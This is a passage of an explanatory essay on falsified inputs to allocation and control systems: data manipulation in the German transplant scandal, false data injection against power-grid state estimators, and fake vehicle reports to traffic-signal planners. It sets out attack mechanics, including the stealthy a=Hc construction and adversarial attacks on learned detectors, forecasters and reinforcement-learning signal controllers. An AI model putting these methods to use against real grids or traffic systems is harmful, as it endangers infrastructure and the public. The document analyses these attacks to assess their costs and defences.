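| Göttingen | 105 | 79 |
| Leipzig | 265 | 76 |
| Munich (rechts der Isar) | 135 | 38 |
| Münster | 67 | 26 |
| The other 20 | 610 | 77 |

These figures overstate how common cheating was, because the auditors checked more files wherever the first ones looked suspicious. They also include violations that involved no false data, such as listing a patient with alcohol-related cirrhosis before six months of abstinence. The auditors saw signs of systematic and deliberate misreporting only at the four named hospitals, according to DRZE's *Inspections in German Transplantation Centers*. The Belgian broadcaster BRF reported that they found minor violations at 15 others and that Münster rejected the accusations.

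The Leipzig hospital said its staff had wrongly registered 38 people as dialysis patients between 2010 and 2012. It suspended three doctors and could not rule out that money had changed hands, according to Medical Xpress' *Transplant scandal prompts German reforms* (2013).

Otto also lists ways to falsify the blood values themselves, including contaminating samples, substituting another patient's blood and giving a blood-thinning drug that raises the INR. These are harder to detect afterwards than an invented dialysis, which the lack of a treatment record or bill can reveal. The laboratory's report on a tampered sample accurately describes what was in the tube.

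Heart and lung programmes had similar problems. Verrel summarises a study of the first full round of audits, which covered 2,153 liver, heart and lung transplants from 2010 to 2012. The auditors found systematic violations in 23 per cent of the 61 programmes and almost 19 per cent of the cases. At one heart centre, doctors gave patients a drug that counted as evidence of urgency, but only at intervals. The centre defended this as modern treatment, but the intervals exactly matched the deadlines for renewing a patient's urgent status.

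### The criminal cases

Prosecutors charged the Göttingen surgeon with attempted manslaughter in eleven cases and with causing bodily harm resulting in death in three. According to DRZE, they asked for eight years in prison and a permanent ban on practising medicine. The regional court acquitted him in May 2015. The prosecutors appealed over eight of the attempted manslaughter cases, and the BGH upheld the acquittal in June 2017.

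In six of the eight cases, the surgeon had arranged for false dialysis reports to go to Eurotransplant. The courts found no sign that anyone had paid him, and they accepted that all his patients urgently needed a liver. To convict him, they would have had to find that he accepted the death of someone he had pushed down the list, and that this person would almost certainly have lived longer with that liver. He knew such a death was possible, but patients with high scores usually received several offers, and the judges accepted that he had trusted that the first person passed over would get another liver in time. They held that he could not have foreseen what would happen to those further down because events were too unpredictable.

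The other two cases concerned women with alcohol-related cirrhosis who had not yet been abstinent for the six months the rules required. They would have died within days without a transplant. The BGH held that medical evidence did not justify such a strict rule and that breaking it could not make the surgeon guilty of attempted manslaughter. The German Medical Association, which writes the allocation rules, added an exception in 2017.

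Parliament responded to the scandal in 2013 by creating a new offence. A doctor who deliberately misreports a patient's condition to gain that patient an advantage on the list can now go to prison for up to two years. The BGH saw this as a possible argument for the surgeon, since parliament would have had little reason to create a milder offence if the same act were already attempted manslaughter.

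Verrel finds the judgment far from convincing and thinks it sent the wrong signal to doctors who manipulate data. He is not neutral, since he chaired the commission that drafts the allocation rules and took part in many of the audits. But his list of other cases supports his complaint that the audits had few criminal consequences. By 2020, Munich prosecutors had dropped an investigation of a heart centre, and the case against an Essen transplant doctor who had spent time in custody had ended without a conviction.

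### Who was harmed

The attack resembles Town C's false report in the reservoir example, except that the doctors who lied did not receive the resource. It is hard to call this theft, because the doctors kept nothing and the livers went to people who were dying. It wasn't sabotage either, since a doctor who moves a patient up the list needs the list to keep working.

Four hypothetical patients have true scores of 32, 29, 26 and 23. A false dialysis entry raises the fourth patient's score from 23 to 34. That patient gets the first liver, and each of the other three has to wait for one more liver. All four may survive if livers arrive quickly, but if they arrive slowly, the patient with a score of 26 may die months later in another country, where the hospital will record a death from liver disease.

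Real lists are even harder to trace. Each liver has its own list because not every organ suits every patient. Doctors also often turn down offers. When several hospitals had refused a liver, Eurotransplant offered it to individual centres, which chose the recipient. Between October 2008 and October 2011, Germany allocated almost 35 per cent of its livers this way.

The score was also a rough measure of need. Experts told the Göttingen court that differences between laboratories' INR results could change a patient's score by three to five points on average and by as many as twelve in extreme cases, nearly as much as a false dialysis entry. The formula also tended to underestimate the need of women and bedridden patients, who often have less muscle and therefore produce less creatinine. A doctor could therefore sincerely believe that a patient deserved a higher place. But the surgeon did not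 know whether the patients he pushed down the list were in greater need, and a doctor who sees only one hospital's patients usually cannot know.

Otto quotes some doctors' excuse that the system had the wrong objective because it gave livers to patients who were already too sick to benefit. There was some evidence for this. In the Eurotransplant area, 79 per cent of recipients with scores below 20 were alive a year after the operation, compared with 57 per cent of those with scores of 35 or more. This is a good reason to debate the rule publicly, but it doesn't justify doctors lying to get secret exceptions for their own patients.

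Otto also names less generous motives, including careers, reputation, bonus payments and the way Germany funds its hospitals. The courts did not find that reputation was the Göttingen surgeon's main motive. In *A revealing scandal*, the social anthropologist Rehsmann (2023) discusses "ambivalent manipulations" alongside structural failures in the transplant system.

The greatest harm may have come from the loss of public trust. Organ donations fell by 12.8 per cent in 2012, according to *Tätigkeitsbericht 2012*, the annual report of Saxony's medical association, the Sächsische Landesärztekammer. DRZE reports 459 donors in the first half of 2013, compared with 548 to 667 in the same months of earlier years. The decline lasted until at least 2015, when there were 10.4 donors per million inhabitants, compared with about 14 from 2006 to 2011, according to Ritschl in *Abstracts DGAV*. In a country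 of about 81 million people, that is nearly 300 fewer donors a year, and one donor can save several patients.

The scandal probably didn't cause the whole fall in donations. The medical journal BMJ reported that critics also blamed the foundation that coordinates donations, and that an anonymous email had accused it of poor management in 2011, before the scandal broke. Even so, the doctors may have deprived more patients of a transplant by discouraging donors than by reordering the waiting list.

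### Audits and second signatures

Since 2012, two commissions have audited every German transplant programme about once every three years, whether or not anyone suspects it of cheating. Hospitals must also convene doctors from several specialties before they put a patient on the waiting list, so that no surgeon can decide alone. Patients and staff can report suspicions to a confidential office.

A second signature helps only if the second person is willing to object. A doctor interviewed by DW doubted that a second signature would help much, because two people had evidently been involved in Göttingen. He wanted approval from a specialist outside transplant medicine.

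In the first round of audits, which covered transplants between 2010 and 2012, the auditors examined 4,308 of 13,449 files, according to the Prüfungskommission und Überwachungskommission's *Bericht 2014/2015* (2015). Verrel reports that violations fell sharply over the next two rounds, and that by 2019 the auditors had found no systematic violations in transplants from 2016 to 2018.

The latest results come from the Prüfungskommission und Überwachungskommission's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2024/2025* (2025), which covers 58 programmes, mostly for transplants from 2019 to 2021, and reports no signs that anyone manipulated patient data. Its tables, however, count only violations serious enough for the commissions to inform prosecutors. The auditors found serious failings at some of the 13 liver programmes, including missing or wrongly composed conferences, so some hospitals had neglected the second-signature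 rule. At one liver programme the failings looked systematic, and the auditors extended their check to 2024. At one heart programme they feared that rule-breaking had given patients an unfair advantage.

The audits would probably catch a repeat of what happened in Leipzig or Göttingen, but they could miss occasional cheating. The auditors usually checked about 20 files at each of the larger liver programmes. If a hospital had falsified one file in twenty, a random sample of 20 would contain no false file about a third of the time. If it had falsified one in four, the chance of missing them all would be less than 1 per cent. The auditors also have to recognise a false file, which is difficult if someone has tampered with the blood sample.

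Verrel concludes that the audits deter manipulation. The timing supports this, but the new criminal offence, the conferences and the publicity all came at about the same time, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

### Newer scores and learned models

Germany's liver rules still referred to a laboratory MELD score when the medical association revised them in September 2023. In July 2023, the United States switched to MELD 3.0, which adds sex, sodium and albumin, a protein made by the liver. It gives women 1.33 extra points, which partly corrects the disadvantage the Göttingen experts described.

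MELD 3.0 has twice as many inputs as the classic formula, but a false dialysis entry would still work. The new score sets creatinine to 3.0 for dialysis patients, and its weight on ln(creatinine) is

11.14 − 1.83 × (3.5 − albumin),

with albumin in grams per decilitre. For a patient with a true creatinine of 1.0 and an albumin level of 3.5, the entry adds 11.14 × ln 3, or about 12 points. At an albumin level of 2.5 it adds about 10. The extra inputs offer little protection because one yes-or-no answer still has such a large effect.

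In March 2018 the United Kingdom introduced the transplant benefit score, which combines 21 facts about the patient with seven about the donor. Statisticians fitted its survival models to past patient records, so it is a simple kind of learned model. For each available liver, it predicts how long a patient would live over the next five years with that liver and how long they would live without a transplant. The difference is the patient's score. More flexible methods, such as neural networks, appear mostly in research and not in national allocation rules.

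The British score ranks patients by expected benefit rather than urgency, which may make one kind of lie less useful. Under MELD, a doctor always helps a patient by making them look sicker. Under a benefit score, the same lie can also reduce the patient's predicted survival after the operation. Suppose a patient would live 2.0 years without a transplant and 4.2 years with one, a benefit of 2.2 years. A false dialysis entry might lower these predictions to 1.2 and 3.8 years. The benefit then rises by 0.4 years to 2.6, half the 0.8-year gain the lie would produce if the score considered only survival without a transplant. But a doctor could now also cheat by making a patient look healthier, for example by hiding a condition that makes the operation less likely to succeed.

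More inputs also give auditors more to compare. A patient with failing kidneys should have other abnormal results, so a doctor who falsely reports dialysis has to falsify those too. But few doctors could tell whether a score based on 28 inputs looks wrong, and false entries left in the records could distort a later model.

The number of inputs probably matters less than who supplies them. Changing the weights, as in Nairobi, would not stop a doctor who controls the whole file. If the dialysis unit and the laboratory sent their results straight to Eurotransplant, the doctor would need their help to invent a dialysis treatment or alter a lab result. A tampered blood sample would still get through unless someone outside the transplant team drew the blood or repeated the test.

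## False measurements in electricity grids

Eurotransplant had little to compare a hospital's report with, because the same hospital supplied the patient's whole file. A grid operator can compare meter readings with one another. The laws of physics relate the quantities that the meters measure, so a single false reading usually contradicts the readings around it. To get past this check, an attacker has to alter several measurements together and keep them consistent, an attack that engineers call false data injection. Researchers have studied it since at least 2009, almost entirely in simulations.

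### From meter readings to dispatch

Meters in substations record how much power flows along the lines and how much enters or leaves the grid at each bus, a point where lines, power plants or customers connect. A communication network carries the readings to the control room. Some readings are wrong and some lines have no meter, so a program called a state estimator looks for the voltages across the grid that best fit all the readings. It can then calculate the flow on every line from those voltages.

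*Cyber Security of the Smart Grid* (Kundur) shows how the control room links this estimate with a forecast of demand. *N-1 Reliability Makes It Difficult for False Data Injection Attacks* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes the next two steps. A contingency analysis simulates the loss of each line in turn and lists the lines that would then carry too much power. The dispatch program then finds the cheapest combination of power plants that meets demand without overloading any line, either now or after one such failure. Engineers call this last requirement the N-1 rule because a grid with N parts must be able to run on N − 1.

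An attacker can inject false data into a grid that uses no AI, because the state estimator is a fixed statistical calculation and the dispatch program is an optimisation program. The demand forecast and newer attack-detection programs use learned models.

### The error check and how to pass it

The textbook model of the readings is

z = Hx + e,

where z is the list of meter readings, x is the list of unknown voltage values and e is the list of measurement errors. H is a table of numbers that converts any set of voltage values into the readings it should produce. The layout of the grid and the electrical properties of its lines determine these numbers. The model is a linear simplification, since real power flows follow nonlinear equations.

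The estimator chooses the values x̂ that make Hx̂ fit the readings z most closely, usually by minimising the sum of the squared differences. The remaining differences, z − Hx̂, are the residual. The software raises an alarm if the size of the residual (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is above a threshold.

Suppose two equally accurate meters measure the same quantity and both read 10. The estimate is 10, and neither reading differs from it. If an attacker changes one reading to 13, the estimate becomes the average, 11.5, and each reading differs from it by a visible 1.5. If the attacker changes both readings to 13, the estimate becomes 13 and both readings match it, so comparing them with the estimate doesn't reveal the error.

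Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that the same trick works on a grid of any size under the linear model. Let a be the list of false amounts that the attacker adds to the readings. If a = Hc for some list of numbers c, the estimate moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂.

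The false readings leave the same residual as the true readings would have, so they pass the check if the true readings would have passed. The attacker can choose any c and so decides how wrong the estimate will be. With the two meters, H is a column of two ones and c is 3, so the false amounts are (3, 3).

At a hypothetical junction, one line brings in 60 megawatts (MW), of which 40 go to a northern district and 20 to a southern one. Each line has a meter that measures only its own flow. If an attacker lowers the northern reading to 30, the two outgoing readings no longer add up to the incoming one, and the best fit leaves an error of about 3.3 MW at every meter. If the attacker also raises the southern reading to 30, the readings add up exactly without any change to the incoming line's meter, and the operator believes that 10 MW of demand has moved from north to south.

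Liu and colleagues tested the attack in simulations of standard networks. The largest had 300 buses and 1,122 meters, and in most cases an attacker needed only 10 of those meters to put a chosen error into one of the estimated values. An attacker who did not mind which values were wrong needed even fewer. An ordinary computer took about a tenth of a second to find an attack that used at most four meters.

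The hard part of the attack is getting the information and the access. Liu and colleagues point out that the attacker has to know H, which changes whenever the operator takes a line out for maintenance or equipment fails. Normally only the control room has the current version. Many of the meters are in guarded substations, and an experienced operator might notice a problem that the software does not detect.

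### A test on real control-room software

Teixeira, Dán and colleagues (2010), in *A Cyber Security Study of a SCADA Energy Management System*, tested the attack on state-of-the-art control-room software connected to a virtual grid with 14 substations. They tried to falsify the flow reading on a line with a nominal value of 260 MW, which was carrying only about 15 MW. When they changed only that reading, they could add 20 MW to it unnoticed, but above 30 MW the software detected the false value and discarded it. When they changed seven readings at five substations at once, they could add 150 MW to the target reading without setting off the bad-data alarm. At 200 MW, the estimator no longer found a solution.

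When the false data added 150 MW, the contingency analysis gave 27 warnings instead of 2, which might lead an operator to change the dispatch unnecessarily or to become suspicious. To add 100 MW to the target, Teixeira and colleagues also had to raise another reading from 40 to 314 MW, which someone comparing it with the previous hour's figure would probably question.

Teixeira and colleagues had calculated the false values from the linear model, while the software used the nonlinear equations. The review *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (2026) argues that this mismatch makes attacks built on the linear model more likely to trigger the alarm. An attacker could avoid the mismatch by using the operator's estimate of the state, but would find it hard to obtain. The experiment suggests that the mismatch gives limited protection, since an error about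 ten times the line's real flow went undetected. But the team changed the values directly in the software's database, so their results do not show how hard it would be to break into five substations.

### Why a false estimate may not overload a line

A false estimate does physical harm only if it leads to a harmful decision. In the usual scenario, the attacker falsifies measurements so that some demand appears to have moved from one place to another and a full line appears to have room. The dispatch program then sends more power through that line and overloads it. Earlier simulations produced such overloads with a simplified dispatch program.

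Chu and colleagues repeated the attack on a synthetic 2,000-bus model of the Texas grid, with a contingency analysis and a more realistic dispatch program. In one trial, the attacker targeted a transformer running at 77 per cent of its capacity at the hour of peak demand. The attacker's simplified calculation predicted an overload, but the real flow did not change. In the simplified program, the transformer was at its limit, so making its load look smaller changed the dispatch. In the realistic program, other limits determined the dispatch, and the false data did not affect them.

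The researchers then gave the attacker an exact copy of the operator's programs and complete knowledge of the grid. The attacker targeted 25 lines and transformers that would come close to their limits if something else failed. The attacks could overload 8 of them, mostly by less than 10 per cent, and only if another specific line or transformer was out of service. The attacker would have to disable that equipment or wait for it to fail. Even then, an overloaded line takes time to heat up and shut down, which gives the operator a chance to fix the problem. One of the attacks would have required control of the measurements at more than 800 buses, almost half the grid.

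Chu and colleagues also looked for overloads in normal operation, with nothing out of service. They found none on the five most heavily loaded lines, even when they let the false data change local demand by up to 90 per cent.

These results suggest that sudden physical damage is unlikely, but they come from one synthetic grid in which no line carried more than 90 per cent of its limit before the attack. A more congested grid would have less spare capacity. The study also covered only overloads. False readings could change electricity prices without overloading anything, although JPMorgan manipulated the California market through bids instead.

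### Altered weather data after a blackout

An attacker who cannot reach the grid's meters may still be able to alter the weather data used to forecast demand, which operators often get from outside suppliers over outside networks. Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025), in *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, simulated how altered weather data could affect power restoration after an outage.

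The study used a modified version of a standard 123-bus model of a local network, split into four microgrids, which are small networks that restart on their own power sources. A neural network forecast demand from the previous 72 hours of weather and electricity use. An optimisation program then used the forecast to decide which customers to reconnect at each stage.

The attacker could change only the weather data, and each value only within a fixed limit. The attack works by finding the few values that affect the forecast most. If the attacker knows the model, they can calculate which values these are. Otherwise, they can query the model with each value slightly raised and slightly lowered, and compare the forecasts. Changing ten values chosen this way raised the forecasting error 2.4 to 3.4 times as much, on average, as a standard attack that did not pick out the most sensitive values.

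Under the restoration plan, one of the four microgrids recovered fully despite the attack. The other three failed at some stage after the attacker had altered eight, six and four weather values, which left about 1, 22 and 81 per cent of their demand without power, respectively.

The worst of these failures came from a forecast error of less than 1 per cent. In that microgrid, the altered forecast for the second stage was 2,822 kilowatts and the real demand was 2,844. The power sources that balance supply and demand could not increase their output fast enough to cover the difference. The same microgrid had coped with a gap of 21 kilowatts at the first stage, when the simulation did not limit how fast these sources could increase their output.

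The attack therefore succeeded largely because the plan had almost no slack. Chao and colleagues assume that the forecast would otherwise be accurate, but they note that demand after a blackout is very hard to model. An accidental error of 1 per cent could have stopped the same plan, so an operator would need both of the precautions they recommend even if nobody tampered with the weather data. The first is to let other sources carry more of the load in the early stages, so that the balancing sources keep some capacity in reserve. The second is to draw up plans that still work if the forecast is wrong.

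### False price forecasts and demand response

In demand response, customers shift their electricity use to other hours for a financial reward. A factory that does this depends on price forecasts, so it might be easier to attack than one that runs at a constant rate. Kortmann and Cramer's *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (2026) concludes that the factory can lose money in such an attack but keeps most of the benefit of demand response.

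Kortmann and Cramer trained a neural network to forecast German electricity prices for the next day. An optimisation program used the forecasts to schedule production at simulated plants, but the study did not model a grid. The attacker knew every detail of the forecasting model and could alter its input data, mainly the expected solar and wind generation.

The study compared an attack that made the forecast as wrong as possible with one that tried to reverse the day's price pattern. The first produced forecasting errors two to three times as large but cost the factories much less. Suppose the real prices in three hours are €40, €60 and €80. A forecast of €70, €90 and €110 is wrong by €30 every hour, but the factory still runs in the cheapest hour. If the forecast is €80, €60 and €40, the average error is smaller, but the factory runs in the most expensive hour.

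The table shows the effect of the upside-down attack on four types of plant in November 2024. The subtle attack changed each input by at most about a tenth of its normal variation, the largest change Kortmann and Cramer judged a person might overlook. The obvious attack made changes five times as large.

| Plant | Savings from demand response | Loss from subtle attack | Loss from obvious attack |
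|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | €81,000 | €2,900 | €60,400 |
| Chlorine | €9,000 | €600 | €8,000 |
| Aluminium | €305,000 | €16,800 | €401,500 |
| Hydrogen | €896,000 | €40,900 | €785,500 |

All four plants kept more than 90 per cent of their savings under the subtle attack. Only the aluminium plant would have done better running at a constant rate, and only under the obvious attack. In a separate test, plants with more flexibility lost more money but about the same share of their savings. The attack did less harm in summer, because solar power gave the day's prices a strong pattern that was hard to reverse.

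Real attackers would rarely know the forecasting model this well, so in that respect the simulated losses are probably too high. But Kortmann and Cramer say that a more sophisticated attack might do more damage than their simple reversal. They suggest automatic anomaly detection as a defence, especially against large changes. Their simulation treats each plant separately, so it cannot show what would happen to the grid if many factories followed the same false forecast and increased production in the same hour.

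### Attacks on learned detectors

The residual check has a known weakness, so researchers have trained neural networks to recognise false data from patterns in the readings. In *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN*, Islam, Kurban and colleagues (2026) tested a new attack against ten learned detectors. They criticise earlier work for assuming that every bus has a sensor and, often, that the attacker can rewrite the readings from all of them. In their simulation of a 300-bus grid, the attacker controls 10, 30, 60 or 100 per cent of the installed sensors.

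Without knowing H, this attacker uses a neural network that learns from past readings how power and voltage normally change together and generates false readings that follow the same patterns. On average across the four levels of access, the false data evaded the learned detectors 84 per cent of the time. It evaded two standard residual checks 83 and 86 per cent of the time.

The attack shows that keeping the grid's layout secret may offer less protection than Liu and colleagues assumed. But the averages include the case in which the attacker controls every sensor. An attacker who has to keep up the deception must also evade the detectors repeatedly. If the chance of evasion were 84 per cent each hour, independent of the other hours, the attacker would go unnoticed for ten hours in a row only about 17 per cent of the time. Islam and colleagues measured how badly the attack distorted the operator's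 picture of demand, but they did not test whether the resulting dispatch would overload a line, which the attacks in the Texas simulation failed to do.

Other detectors help operators find lines that an attacker has cut or damaged. *HKD-ACPA* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2026) simulates an attack on such a detector, a combination of three neural networks, in grids with 30 and 118 buses. The attacker damages lines in one area, blocks the readings from that area and falsifies up to nine readings from neighbouring buses, each by no more than 25 per cent. The attacker knows the local layout and has intercepted some of the detector's past outputs. They use these to train an imitation of the detector, which they then use to work out the false readings without querying the real one.

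Ren and colleagues ran 1,000 test cases on each grid. On the smaller grid, the detector found every damaged line in 258 cases before the false data went in. The attack then made it miss at least one line in 74 per cent of those cases. On the larger grid, the detector initially found every damaged line in 408 cases, and the attack succeeded in 46 per cent of them. Random changes to the readings succeeded in about 25 per cent of cases on both grids. On the smaller grid, the attack also raised the share of undamaged lines that the detector wrongly flagged from 5 to 50 per cent.

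The detector was unreliable even without false data. It missed at least one damaged line in most of the original test cases, and on the larger grid it wrongly flagged 30 per cent of the undamaged lines. A control room that relied only on the detector to send out repair crews would already be wasting many trips.

Ren and colleagues suggest encrypting the detector's confidence scores or making them less precise, so that an attacker has less to copy. Operators could also authenticate the readings from buses next to the blocked area and check the detector's results against the power flow equations.

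### No documented attack on a working grid

There appears to be no documented case of an attacker using coordinated false readings to distort a working grid's state estimate. The attackers who cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in 2015 opened circuit breakers directly, and the 2025 attack on Polish energy sites also targeted control equipment.

This is probably because there are easier ways to do more damage. An outsider who can rewrite readings at several substations has already broken into equipment that may also control the breakers. Teixeira and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with the resources their experiment assumed could most likely do something more devastating. Chu and colleagues make a similar point about attacks that need a second line to fail, since someone who can disable lines at will could cause a blackout without false data.

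The lack of known cases is weaker evidence about attacks that aim only to raise costs or shift prices, because a slightly more expensive dispatch may not lead to an investigation as a blackout does. An insider in the control room would avoid much of the difficulty of an attack, because they could look up the current H and might have access to the database that Teixeira and colleagues altered.

### What the defences cost

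An operator can rule out false data injection in the linear model by protecting enough meters. In the two-meter example, one protected meter is enough, because it would still read 10 and expose any change to the other. At the junction, the operator has to protect two of the three meters, since there are two unknown demands. In general, the operator must be able to calculate the whole state of the grid from the protected readings alone. For the 300-bus network with 1,122 meters, this means protecting about 300 of them. Protecting fewer meters still helps, because it leaves the attacker fewer combinations of readings to choose from.

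Protection also has to cover the whole path from the meter to the estimator. *Co-simulation for Cyber Security Analysis* (2017) identifies three places where an attacker could alter readings: the substation unit that collects them, the communication network and the main computer in the control room. It adds that common industrial communication protocols did not always include adequate security when they were published. Encryption can secure the network, but if an attacker alters a reading inside the substation unit, the system will encrypt and deliver the false value.

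Adding meters makes an attack harder but does not rule it out. On the virtual grid that Teixeira and colleagues used, an attacker could falsify any one of about a third of the readings by changing only three or four in total, and any one of another third by changing six to ten. Installing every possible meter raised these numbers, but every reading that had been open to attack remained so. They measured security by the number of meters an attacker has to alter and did not estimate the cost in money. The benefit also depends on where the new meters go. All the readings from a substation usually pass through the same unit, so adding a second meter there may not make an attack any harder.

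Operators can also leave more room for error. Chu and colleagues suggest setting the limits on vulnerable lines below their real capacity, so that the actual flow stays within a safe range even when the dispatch program receives false data. The operator then sometimes has to use a more expensive power plant because the line to a cheaper one has reached its reduced limit. The N-1 rule has the same drawback, but grids already follow it to guard against ordinary equipment failures, so its protection against false data costs nothing extra.

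Engineers can make forecasts more robust by training the model on deliberately altered inputs. Kortmann and Cramer cite studies of solar and wind forecasting in which this made the models harder to manipulate but less accurate. Like the resistant scoring rule in Nairobi, a robust forecast loses some accuracy when nobody is cheating, so the operator may have to keep more power plants on standby every day. This training is also unlikely to remove a backdoor that someone has already planted in the model.

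A cheaper precaution may be to compare weather data from two suppliers before using it in the forecast. The attacker would then have to alter both sets of data in the same way, as with the two meters. But if both suppliers resell data from the same weather service, an attacker who breaks into that service can alter both sets at once.

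## One falsified vehicle in a traffic signal system

A traffic signal that relies on radio messages from cars may have no other data to check those messages against. Researchers showed in 2018 that one car sending false messages could raise the total delay at a simulated junction by about two thirds. In a power grid, by contrast, an attacker has to alter several meters at once to hide a false reading, because each meter's readings can be checked against the others.

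The attack targeted the Intelligent Traffic Signal System (I-SIG), a prototype funded by the US Department of Transportation. I-SIG is an optimisation program with no learned model. Engineers had tested it at real junctions in Anthem, Arizona, and Palo Alto, California, where it cut total delay by 26.6 per cent.

### How the planner chooses green times

Connected cars regularly broadcast their position and speed. A roadside computer uses these messages to estimate when each car will reach the stop line. It then counts the cars expected to arrive in each of the next 130 seconds for each of the eight movements that have their own signal, such as a left turn from the south.

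A car's delay is the time between when it arrives and when it can leave. The planner searches for the green times that minimize total delay, within the minimum and maximum that the signal hardware enforces.

It has only five to seven seconds to finish. The roadside computers were slow, so the developers limited each plan to two stages, which gives every movement only one green per plan. A plan this short can't always serve every car. The planner therefore looks first for the plans that leave the fewest cars unserved, and among those picks the one with the least delay. This amounts to minimising

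M × U + D,

where U is the number of reported cars left unserved, D is the total delay in seconds, and M is so large that no amount of delay outweighs one unserved car. In honest traffic the shortcut seemed harmless, since two-stage plans caused only 6.5 per cent more delay than five-stage plans.

### Why one late car can hold the green

At a hypothetical junction, five cars are waiting on North Road and 20 on East Road. The planner gives North Road one green light and then East Road one. A car leaves every two seconds, and changing the lights takes five seconds. North Road needs 10 seconds of green, so East Road's green starts after 15 seconds. The 25 cars wait a total of 750 seconds.

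An attacker now falsely reports a car that will reach North Road's stop line in 40 seconds. The planner keeps North Road green for those 40 seconds, even though the road is empty for 30 of them, and East Road's light turns green after 45. Each of the 20 cars on East Road waits 30 seconds longer, which adds 600 seconds and brings the total wait to 1,350.

If North Road could have a second green after East Road's, the false car would appear to wait only 20 seconds, and a planner that minimised delay alone would choose that delay to save the other drivers 600 seconds. But with one green per road, postponing the car means leaving it unserved, and any M above 600 makes that the worse choice. The planner calculates correctly, but its objective lets one late report outweigh 20 waiting cars.

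### The attack on I-SIG

*Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack on the I-SIG software, tested on simulated traffic because jamming a real junction would have been unethical. The attacker controls the radio unit of one car, which can be parked at a nearby petrol station. The car uses its genuine digital certificate, so its messages pass the authenticity check even though the position and speed are false. The attacker also knows the planning program and the junction's layout, and uses a laptop to choose a false position in the few seconds while the lights change.

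Across 873 snapshots of traffic at a typical junction, the most damaging false report in each raised total delay by an average of 68.1 per cent. In nearly every snapshot, this report described a car due to arrive very late. I-SIG normally cuts delay by 26.6 per cent, so the attack brings delay to 0.734 × 1.681, or about 123 per cent of what it would be without the system. This comparison is rough because the 26.6 per cent figure came from different junctions. In a later simulation of a real junction, based on an hour of traffic filmed there, a continuous attack raised delay by 66.7 per cent.

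When the planner used five-stage plans, it could postpone the late car, and the increase fell to 11.5 per cent on the snapshots and 4.8 per cent at the real junction. The attacker could still request a green light for an empty lane or claim to arrive just after a green was due to end.

These longer plans help only if nearly all cars are connected, which the US government expected to take 25 to 30 years. Until then, I-SIG has to estimate where the unconnected cars are. It finds the farthest stopped connected car in each lane and assumes that the space in front of it is filled with queued cars, one every 6.56 metres. A single false report of a car stopped 300 metres back can therefore make I-SIG estimate a queue of about 45 cars.

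In the simulation of the real junction, this attack raised delay by 133 to 193 per cent, even with five-stage plans. The longer plans made delays worse over time because the planner could repeatedly postpone the same real cars. Queues of left-turning cars spilled out of their lanes and blocked traffic going straight. On one approach, about 22 per cent of drivers who arrived during the jam needed more than seven minutes for a trip that normally took half a minute.

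### Controllers that learn by trial and reward

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, usually in a simulation, and training strengthens the ones that earn a high reward. A signal controller trained this way learns which queues to serve without anyone writing the rule. In *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles*, Qu, Tang and Ma (2021) warned that such controllers fully "trust" the information vehicles send.

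*A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman, 2026) tested an attack on a controller trained to run the traffic lights at a simulated junction in Cologne. The controller chooses which signals are green every ten seconds, based on the queues and waiting times in eight lanes. Without an attack, the average wait was 5.3 seconds, compared with 38.9 seconds under a fixed timetable. The attacker could add up to 10 or 20 false cars to each of the two lanes on one approach.

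| Attacker's method | Average wait, up to 10 false cars per lane | Average wait, up to 20 false cars per lane |
|---|---|---|
| Random false counts | 9.8 s | 16.2 s |
| Imitation of the controller, trained on one approach | 15.4 s | 27.2 s |
| Imitation of the controller, trained on all approaches | 16.7 s | 26.7 s |
| Always the largest allowed count | 17.5 s | 28.4 s |

An attacker who always claimed the longest possible queue did at least as much damage as one who used the more sophisticated methods. In a separate test, the attacker gained almost nothing from complete knowledge of the controller's internal workings, so keeping them secret would do little to protect the controller.

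With 10 false cars per lane, the attacker's approach received 66 per cent of the green time instead of 46 per cent. The average wait there fell from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds, while on the other approaches it rose from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds. A selfish driver is unlikely to do this to save half a second, so the attack makes more sense for someone who wants to cause disruption.

Saleh and colleagues repeated the attack on five newly trained controllers. The average wait under these controllers rose from 5.4 to 11.9 seconds, so the controller in the table was more vulnerable than most. The smaller attack also involves up to 20 false cars in total. Saleh and colleagues do not claim that one car with a valid certificate could pose as that many, which would depend on how the city collects the reports.

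One false car may be enough if cars also report the vehicles around them, because one sender can then invent many cars, as with I-SIG's estimated queues. In *Learning Adversarial Attacks on Adaptive Traffic Signal Control Systems Under Cooperative Perception*, Li, Zhu and Feng (2025) simulated a false connected car that claimed to have detected other vehicles, and average delay under a learned controller rose by 62.5 per cent. They trained the attacking program by reinforcement learning too, and its reward included a penalty for the number of false vehicles.

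Stern and Kiani (2026), in *Cybersecurity of next-generation traffic signal control with CAVs*, simulated four junctions in Hennepin County, Minnesota, each with its own learned controller. They repeatedly added an average of about one to five false vehicles, depending on the severity of the attack, to the counts for a randomly chosen movement. The more they added, the more cars stood still. In the Cologne simulation, random false counts did much less damage than targeted ones, so a targeted attack in Minnesota might have done more harm.

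The fixed timetable in the Minnesota study was unaffected because it uses no traffic data. Such timetables are protected only against false traffic data, although Stern calls them "bulletproof when it comes to cybersecurity" in CCAT's *Research probes cyber risks in next-generation traffic signals*. Gao and Liu (2026), in *A Systematic Security Analysis of Traffic Signal Controllers*, found 17 security flaws in three controllers. Engineers had tried out two of these controllers at real junctions. Some of the flaws could cause conflicting green lights or shorten pedestrians' crossing time. The tests did not include the separate safety monitor in a roadside cabinet, which might catch some of these errors. By contrast, false position reports sent to I-SIG only cause delay.

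Learned controllers and I-SIG both rely on unchecked reports, but the 2018 attack also depended on a specific rule, the priority for unserved cars. Engineers could trace the damage to that rule and prevent most of it with longer plans. In a learned controller, a report's influence depends on thousands of numbers in a neural network, so engineers have to measure it by testing.

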